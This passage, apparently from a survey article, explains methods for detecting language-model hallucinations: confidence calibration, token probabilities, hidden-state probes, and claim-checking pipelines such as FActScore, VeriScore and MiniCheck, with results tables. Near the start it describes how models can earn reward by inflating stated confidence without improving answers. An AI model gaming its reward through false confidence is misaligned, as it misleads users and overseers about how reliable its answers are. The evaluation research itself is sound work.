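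Newer models aren't always better either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a wrong answer scores 0.96 at 98% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Larger models scored better within each family, and more reasoning generally helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in the study and behind models from the previous generation.

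Language models state high confidence partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Phrases that expressed certainty scored 0.82, which was lower than plain statements but higher than hedged ones. The human raters were also biased against hedging.

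Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high scores, even for answers that had lost the original comparison. A language model trained with these reward models can therefore earn more reward by raising its confidence score without improving its answer.

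Research on the models' internals fits this account. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the overconfidence to a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found separate internal signals for how confident a model sounds and how likely it is to be right. The second signal may therefore be readable even when the stated confidence is useless.

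### Asking another model

A second model can act as a judge. It receives the question and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. If the prompt also includes a source text, this becomes a knowledge check, which the next section covers. Without a source, the judge can compare the answer only with what it learned in training.

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a second model judging its answers would also get 20 wrong. If their gaps in knowledge were unrelated, the judge would miss about four of the first model's 20 errors and could catch the rest. If they had the same gaps, the judge could approve all 20. Using a judge from another company helps only with errors the two models don't share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a misprint repeated on many websites is likely to mislead both.

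A model that judges its own answers has all the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. This is to be expected, since a model already gave a fairly high probability to any wrong answer it wrote. The largest model they tested had 52 billion parameters and is now old, so the size of the effect may be different in today's models.

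Judging an answer works better when checking it is easier than producing it. For example, confirming that 97 × 89 = 8,633 is much quicker than finding the two factors. Checking a fact such as a drug's target is no easier than recalling it, because the judge must have learned the fact either way. Kadavath and colleagues found that the answers their models endorsed were right considerably more often than the models' answers overall, and that this gap grew with model size.

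### Reading the token probabilities

Grey-box access gives the probability p of each token in the answer. The standard scores use its negative logarithm, −ln p, which is 0 for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. For an answer of N tokens:

average = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

maximum = the largest single value of −ln p

perplexity = exp(average)

Perplexity ranks answers exactly as the average log-probability does. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means the model put all the probability on one option every time.

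Suppose a model writes "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95 for the first four tokens and 0.3 for the D. On another run it writes "Sotorasib latches onto KRAS G12C". The correct C has a probability of 0.6, but the unusual word "latches" has only 0.02, and every other token has 0.9 or 0.95.

| Answer | Average | Perplexity | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" (wrong) | 0.33 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
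| "Sotorasib latches onto KRAS G12C" (right) | 0.78 | 2.18 | 3.91 |

All three scores rate the correct answer as riskier because a token's probability depends on both what the model might claim and how it might word the claim. "Latches" has a low probability because the model could also have used "targets" or "binds", and that choice of wording doesn't affect whether the claim about the drug is correct.

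Answer length also affects both scores. If the wrong answer continued for another 45 tokens, each with probability 0.95, its average negative log-probability would fall from 0.33 to 0.08, though the error remained. The maximum would stay at 1.20, which may be why scoring by the least likely token did well in Manakul and colleagues' test of GPT-3's biographies. But a longer answer has more places for an unlikely word to appear, which can raise the maximum even when the answer is correct.

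A related score is the entropy over all the tokens the model could have chosen at each step. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, entropy from a single pass separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did. Token scores are therefore a sensible first choice for short answers when the vendor supplies the probabilities.

A model's probabilities can be too extreme after training on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked badly calibrated, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so it makes the percentages more believable without making the model better at telling right options from wrong ones.

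### P(True): turning the verdict into one token

P(True) combines self-judgement with token probabilities, and gets around the problem of wording. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and its proposed answer, then ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to option A:

P(True) = P("A" | question, proposed answer, the two options)

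If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.7, it estimates a 70% chance that its answer is true. Answers that use "targets" and "latches onto" should now get similar scores, because the score comes from the probability of one letter, however the model phrased the answer.

The idea for P(True) came from multiple-choice tests, on which large models were well calibrated as long as they could see the lettered options. However, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, with typical scores close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration, but did less to help the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

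Showing the model five of its own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers, but that version partly relies on comparing samples. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a version of P(True) that also used the samples, along with up to 20 solved examples, so we can't tell from its lower score there how P(True) would do with a single answer.

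### Training a classifier on hidden states

White-box access opens up the hidden states. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the next layer uses. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts something about the text. The simplest is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Running the probe adds almost no computation to writing the answer. Most of the work is getting labelled examples to train it on.

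SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a classifier on statements already labelled true or false. The language model reads each statement, and the classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, learns to predict the label from the model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a separate classifier for each of five layers in the second half of two 32-layer models. They trained on five topics and tested on another, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning the topic.

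Testing a probe on a new topic is still fairly easy on the probe if the statements look like those it was trained on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of the statements, tested SAPLMA and other probes on the altered versions, and concluded that the models' representations of truth rely on "superficial resemblance".

The classifier that did worse than semantic entropy in Farquhar and colleagues' tests was a simpler probe on the final hidden state, trained to predict whether the model had answered a question correctly. It did even worse when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on another. This is a serious weakness, since people tend to need a detector most on questions whose answers nobody has checked yet.

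Kadavath and colleagues had already measured how uneven this transfer can be. They trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". For each question they drew 30 answers and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The AUROCs for their largest model were:

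| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but badly to stories, and the trivia score alone could not have predicted which tasks would go wrong. Varied training helped even with an unfamiliar task, raising the score on school mathematics, which was in neither training set, from 0.624 to 0.752.

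### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Marking answers as right or wrong takes work and requires someone who knows the correct answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they store the hidden state from one answer, then draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy. They choose a threshold that splits the entropies into a low and a high group, with as little spread within the groups as possible. For values of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.1, the threshold would fall between 0.5 and 1.8. They then train a linear probe to predict the group from the stored hidden state.

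Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state and no repeated sampling. Kossen and colleagues read that state at the end of the answer or at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Reading it at the end of the question is only slightly less accurate, and could let a system decline the question or search for a source before answering. But the score then depends only on the question, so the answers G12C and G12D would get the same score.

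The probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the type of question. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B background passages containing the answers to trivia questions, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training included no such passages.

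These entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On question sets that neither type had seen, the entropy probes did better by 2 to 10 AUROC points out of 100, depending on the model. Neither type did as well as methods that draw ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations because it is a property of the model itself, whereas a probe trained on correctness may learn shortcuts, such as which subjects the model is bad at.

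An entropy probe also shares semantic entropy's weakness with consistent errors. When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, the training label is "low" entropy, so even a probe that predicted every label correctly would not flag the error.

### Do the other probes detect truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a probe trained on correctness mostly has this problem too, even though its labels come from outside the model. In their example, "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in a model's training data. That association produces a correct answer about where Obama studied and a wrong one about where he was born, through much the same internal process. An invented birthplace for the obscure Brenda Johnston comes from a different process, since the model has no strong association to draw on.

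They tested this on 12,293 short prompts built from the database Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called the error associated, like Chicago, if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then trained separate probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers.

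| Signal, for LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes did poorly even with 1,000 associated errors to learn from, and token probability did no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the answer is true. The 0.69 result means there could be some further signal, but not enough to rely on.

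Associated errors made up only 16% of this model's errors overall, but their share was 29% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and about 1% for those with the fewest. A test full of obscure names would therefore overstate how well a probe works on the subjects people often ask about. The experiments cover two small open-weight models completing single facts, so the proportions may be quite different for a large model writing at length.

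### Finding invented names as the model writes

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scores every token in a long answer to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as they appear.

The probe's training labels come from web searches. Models wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities and searched for evidence on each one. An entity counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or was insufficient to support it. Because the facts are checked during training, the probe needs no search when in use. It takes only hidden states as input, so it can catch an error only if the error leaves some trace in them.

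In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Part of the training therefore rewards the probe for scoring at least one token high in a false entity and every token low in a true one. An entity's final score is its highest token score. The team also tried a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers. These can change what the model writes, but an extra penalty during training kept the change close to zero with little loss of accuracy.

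The results for Llama-3.3-70B, as AUROCs, were:

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

This transfer is encouraging because the training data included no mathematics and no medical answers of this kind. Transfer from short answers to long ones was weaker. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long text however many examples they had, while probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on trivia. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. Someone could therefore check a closed model's answer by running it through an open-weight model and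 applying a probe to that model's activations.

The LoRA probe is still too inaccurate for unattended use. With a threshold that flags 10% of genuine entities, it finds 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. In a text with 45 genuine entities and 5 invented ones, it would catch three or four of the invented ones and wrongly flag four or five genuine ones. The labels are also imperfect. In a test with 904 errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method can also miss a false link between two real entities, since neither name is invented.

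Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". This made the remaining answers more accurate, but about half of the correct answers were lost when hallucinations were cut meaningfully. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that a linear probe misses more complex patterns. It reports better detection.

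### Probes for reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before the final answer, which seems to weaken the simpler signals. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.61. Stated certainty had an AUROC below 0.5 on all four sets, so the model tended to express more certainty when it was wrong. Perplexity probably did poorly because once a trace has reached an answer, the model assigns that answer a high probability, even if the trace went wrong much earlier.

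Their method looks at how easily the answer could have been different:

1. The model writes its trace and answer as usual.
2. The program goes back to the hidden state at the end of the trace, adds a little random noise, and lets the model write another answer. It does this six times.
3. The same model judges whether each new answer agrees with the original.
4. A single linear layer learns to transform the hidden states of the answers so that those of agreeing answers lie close together and those of disagreeing ones lie far apart.

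The noise is needed only in training. In use, the program transforms the hidden state of one answer and passes it to an ordinary probe. Adding noise at the end of the reasoning trace worked best. Earlier noise changed the reasoning itself, and later noise came after the model had begun to commit to an answer.

For Qwen3-8B, the transformation raised the AUROC of a supervised probe from 0.79 to 0.84 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from 0.67 to 0.78 on hard mathematics. An unsupervised probe, which needs no marked answers, rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA and mathematics test sets contained only about 200 and 125 questions, so small differences between methods mean little, but nearly all the comparisons favoured the transformed states. The transformation also carried over to new material. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia when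 Zhang and colleagues trained it on school mathematics, compared with 0.92 when they trained it on trivia.

The training signal is again agreement, this time between answers that start from slightly different internal states. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the detector's error. One term in that limit measures how badly this agreement, or stability, predicts truth, and better training of the linear layer doesn't reduce it. On school mathematics, stability alone classified 80.7% of answers correctly. A misconception that stays the same despite the noise would look like a correct answer.

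## How does checking against outside knowledge work, and where does it go wrong?

An encyclopedia could expose such a misconception. Comparing a long answer with an outside source usually takes five steps. Here is an invented biography as an example: "Ruth Hale was a chemist. Born in Leeds, she moved to Toronto in 1958, where she won the Marlow Medal."

1. The checker splits the text into atomic claims: Hale was a chemist, she was born in Leeds, she moved to Toronto in 1958, and she won the medal there.
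2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She won the medal there" becomes "Ruth Hale won the Marlow Medal while living in Toronto".
3. It looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or through a search engine.
4. A language model or a smaller NLI model compares the claim with the evidence and decides whether it is supported, contradicted or not found.
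5. The checker combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose we check a biography against a single article about a chemist named Ruth Hale, who was born in Leeds and moved to Toronto in 1956. Of the biography's four claims, two are supported, one is contradicted, and one, about a medal, is not found in the article. If the score is the share of supported claims, the biography gets 50%.

### FActScore: checking biographies against Wikipedia

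Most current systems descend from the one that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built to measure how factual a model's long answers are. The score for one answer is simple:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues define support relative to a source the user trusts, rather than truth in general. They assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Equal weighting is still crude, since a wrong date for a minor award lowers the score as much as a wrong profession.

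Human annotators first checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 each. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 atomic facts, depending on the system that wrote them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. When two annotators checked the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, and all three systems made more mistakes later in a biography.

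Min and colleagues then automated the process. InstructGPT splits the biography into claims, a retrieval program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model uses them to label each claim true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version of this checker came within two percentage points of the human score.

This doesn't mean that 98% of its verdicts were right, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in the average. Labelling claims at random would get half the verdicts wrong, but it would give every system a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from the score that human annotators gave InstructGPT. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller LLaMA-based checker did, but often gave a less accurate total, because its mistakes were mostly in one direction, marking unsupported facts as supported. A total with a small error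 is good enough for ranking models, but someone who wants to know whether Hale won a medal needs that individual verdict to be right.

### SAFE and VeriScore: checking against the web

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on many more subjects. They also used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers on 38 topics. SAFE extracts claims much as FActScore does, rewrites vague references such as "he", drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question, and searches for evidence on the rest.

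Wei and colleagues also addressed a weakness in FActScore, which gives 100% to an answer containing a single true claim. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision with recall up to a chosen number of facts, K:

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Here N is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. If S is 0, the score is 0. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.45 and an F1@K of 0.60. An answer with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, has a precision of only 0.70, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.82. The longer answer scores higher even though it has nine unsupported claims and the shorter one has only one. That may be fair if the user wanted a thorough answer, but it makes F1@K a poor way to detect hallucination.

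The result also depends on the value of K. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims that models made in each type of text, which ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the same method with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead, so scores with the same name may not be comparable.

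SAFE's two clean-up steps, the rewriting and the relevance check, are expensive. Song and colleagues estimated that the prompt templates for these steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4, before adding any text to check. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests in which SAFE extracted 94 claims from an average answer of 465 words, which required 94 searches and 125 model calls. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE's balanced accuracy against human labels (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger model might do better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one because SAFE was too expensive to run.

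Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked, meaning those about a specific event or state. It reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names and places as it extracts claims, without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Checking 400 answers with commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, so Song and colleagues also trained smaller open-weight models to do the work.

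### What the newer checkers changed

Most of the recent work aims to check an answer with fewer searches and model calls. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (*VeriFastScore*, 2025) found that VeriScore took about 100 seconds and 60 calls for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Their replacement searches for each sentence instead of each claim. It then gives the whole answer and all the results to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to extract and judge every claim in one pass. It is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.80. GPT-4o, with a few examples in the prompt but no special training, reached a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore.

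The faster system matches VeriScore less closely on single claims. It gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same verdict, gave 18% the opposite verdict and missed 15%. Some of these disagreements could be improvements, since VeriScore is sometimes wrong, but the faster system was trained on VeriScore's output and probably repeats many of its mistakes.

ElementCheck, the system by Wang and colleagues, identifies the entities in a sentence and the connections between them. If these form a single, compact network, it judges the whole sentence in one step. Otherwise it judges each connection separately, and if the evidence doesn't settle some part, it rewrites that part as a new claim and searches again.

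The second search mattered more than the amount of evidence. With ten search results per sentence and no second search, the checker caught 16% of unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of results lowered this to 11%, and using passages from full web pages lowered it to 9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the additional text contained more noise. A second search on the unsettled parts, again with ten results, raised the figure to 52%. However, the share of supported sentences that the checker recognised fell from 95% to 89%.

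*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training one model to run the entire check. The model groups claims about the same person, place or event so that one search can cover several, and writes short notes on what it finds. It skips the search when it is highly confident about every claim in a group. The paper compares this model with earlier systems, including FIRE, which keeps searching until it can judge a claim. The last two columns of the table below show results on a set of answers with human labels. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't score well by approving everything.

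| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |

EAVer has the best results here and uses about a fifth as many searches as the system with the next fewest. It still labels more than one in three unsupported claims as supported, so a "supported" verdict from any of these systems is far from a guarantee.

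In the last row, Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, surprisingly had a higher macro-F1 than every earlier pipeline that searched the web. A strong model's training evidently covers much of what a search would find, and the model may also reason better about a claim than the models inside the older pipelines. But when EAVer skips a search because its confidence is high, it too relies on memory, and it may have learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Skipping searches can therefore let errors through, although most of the claims EAVer is confident about may well be true.

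### When the source is already there

When a model writes from a supplied text, the checker can skip the search and test whether the output is faithful to that text. This applies to summaries and to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them.

Failing to find a claim in a given document means something different from failing to find it on the web. If a summary of a company report mentions a lawsuit that isn't in the report, the summary is unfaithful even if the lawsuit is real. A web search that finds no trace of the lawsuit doesn't establish whether it is real.

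*MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a small model can check facts against source passages. Its best version has 770 million parameters and matched the accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, at one four-hundredth of the cost. The low cost matters because a biography with 26 to 41 facts, each checked against five passages, needs 130 to 205 comparisons.

Most of the gain came from the training data. For every fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, such as "Hale joined the Marlow laboratory in 1958" and "The Marlow laboratory is in Toronto". It then wrote a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence produced a second document that looks almost the same but no longer shows that Hale worked in Toronto. Training on such pairs teaches the model to combine information across sentences and to detect when part of it is missing. With this training, MiniCheck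 could judge whole sentences without first splitting them into atomic claims.

When there are several documents, MiniCheck scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score:

claim is supported if max(score₁, score₂, …) > 0.5

This works if one document contains everything needed. If the 1958 date is in one document and the laboratory's location is in another, both scores could be low unless the checker combines the documents first. The rule also ignores disagreement between documents, so one mistaken document that supports a claim outweighs four that contradict it.

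The tests for such checkers also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 test items and found 6.7% mislabeled and another 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 from 76 to 86. Removing hard cases was bound to raise the score somewhat, but a difference of a few points between two checkers on the original items is weak evidence that one is better.

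*RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of errors that models made naturally, with human labels for the exact words that are wrong. It contains about 18,000 answers, covering question answering, news summaries and descriptions of structured data, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The labels separate statements that conflict with the source from statements that have no basis in it, and obvious cases from subtle ones. On the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained at least one error, compared with 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. In the original tests, a Llama model trained on the collection competed well with prompted general-purpose models such as GPT-4,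 but no method reliably found the exact words that were wrong.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether models write answers that are faithful to a supplied document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), prompts combine a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models first disqualify answers that don't fulfil the request, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying almost nothing. They then count an answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it. The first version had 1,719 examples and three judges from different companies. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as an early leader with 83.6%.

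*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for a second version with improved judges, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The paper also tests models on factual questions they had to answer from memory.

| Model | Faithful to the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
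| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

All three companies have since released newer models, but the table still shows that a model's ability to recall facts is a poor predictor of its faithfulness to documents. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recalling facts but less faithful to documents. Similarly, o3 was nearly twice as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash at recalling facts but only about half as faithful.

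### Claims that split badly

In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE split one description of a museum into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the ranking is wrong, two of the four claims are still true and the text scores 50%. SAFE also extracted the claim "3.2 is a number", which counts as correct however inaccurate the text is.

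Splitting can also remove details that a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without the year and the exclusion, the claim could conflict with a reliable source that counts differently. VeriScore keeps these details in the claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. *TriQua* stores the main fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The checker can read all three together and still mark only the year as wrong, which would give the sentence two points out of three.

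The practical gain is modest. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, their scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with about 0.09 for VeriScore. Biographies may be an easy test, since most of their facts are simple.

Some sentences can't be split into facts that can be checked separately. According to one answer that Song and colleagues collected, a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

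A checker can also miss claims entirely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, VeriScore with GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on only 25% of the sentences in a set of texts about catalysis, a branch of chemistry. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it covered 86%. Some sentences may only appear to be missing because of how the researchers matched claims to sentences. But a factuality score is hard to interpret if it leaves out three quarters of a technical text with no indication that it has done so, so users also need to know how much of the text the score covers.

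### Evidence that is missing, outdated or wrong

Song and colleagues had annotators judge the search results for 320 claims. The first result helped decide a claim only 36% of the time, and the tenth 13%. Claims that read like an encyclopedia entry were easiest to check, because a page often stated them in nearly the same words. The claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, was much harder. The results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and the short extracts from web pages gave too little background to judge the claim.

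This limit comes from the search as much as from the model that reads the results. *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani) likewise found that web evidence generally helps, but how much it helps depends on the quality of retrieval.

Sources can be wrong too. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. One was about the film *Kick*. According to the text of a Wikipedia article, its director won several debut awards for the film, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one, and the news article cited for the others didn't mention them. Citations didn't help identify errors either, since 36% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had one, as did 38% of its unsupported sentences.

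In the test by Song and colleagues, only 7 of the 320 claims had conflicting evidence. That probably understates the problem of bad sources, because pages that copy the same mistake agree with one another. Old pages can also make correct claims seem wrong. A checker that compares a correct population figure for 2026 with a page from 2020 can avoid this error only if both the claim and the evidence are dated and it compares the dates.

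### Why "not found" is not "false"

In three of the 30 cases that Min and colleagues examined, the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the fact wasn't on the page they were reading. For example, the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* was true, but the annotators checked his Wikipedia page, which doesn't mention it, and not the newspaper's, which does.

Many scores hide this difference by counting "not found" and "contradicted" together as "unsupported". The verdicts on the 320 claims show how much is at stake:

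| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55.0% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

If inconclusive claims count against the text, 55% of the claims pass, but this in effect assumes that every inconclusive claim is false. If the score leaves them out, 176 of 185 pass (95%), which in effect assumes that inconclusive claims are true about as often as settled ones. Even if every settled verdict is right, the true share could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, based on these verdicts alone.

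The same choice changes Ruth Hale's score. Two of the four claims about her are supported, one is contradicted, and the one about the medal was not found. Her score is 50% if the checker counts the medal claim as an error and 67% if the checker leaves it out. If a second search found her name on a list of medal winners, the score would be 75%.

When a source doesn't mention a claim, how strongly that counts against the claim depends on whether a good source would have mentioned it. Another of PerplexityAI's claims was that the actress Julia Faye had a notable role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim, since at least one of the pages ought to list a notable role. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities over the years. His page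 doesn't mention that either, but many people give to charity without anyone recording it on Wikipedia. A checker that gives both omissions the same weight will be too harsh on the charity claim or too lenient on the film claim.

Letting the checker answer "uncertain" is a partial remedy. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in half of a set of true passages and asked 14 models which passages were false. An "uncertain" verdict earned half a point, so answering "uncertain" every time would have scored 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Web search improved detection only partly.

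Qiu and colleagues also wrote descriptions of people and things that don't exist. No source will contradict a description of an invented person, so finding nothing is the only clue. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain" to the English descriptions, while some smaller models more readily called them false and so caught more of the inventions. The researchers suspect that this partly reflects overconfidence. A model that calls every unfamiliar name an invention would also reject obscure real people.

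The most useful report for readers gives separate counts, such as "two supported, one contradicted, one not found." A single percentage doesn't show readers which claim to correct and which to look up.

### True claims in a false order

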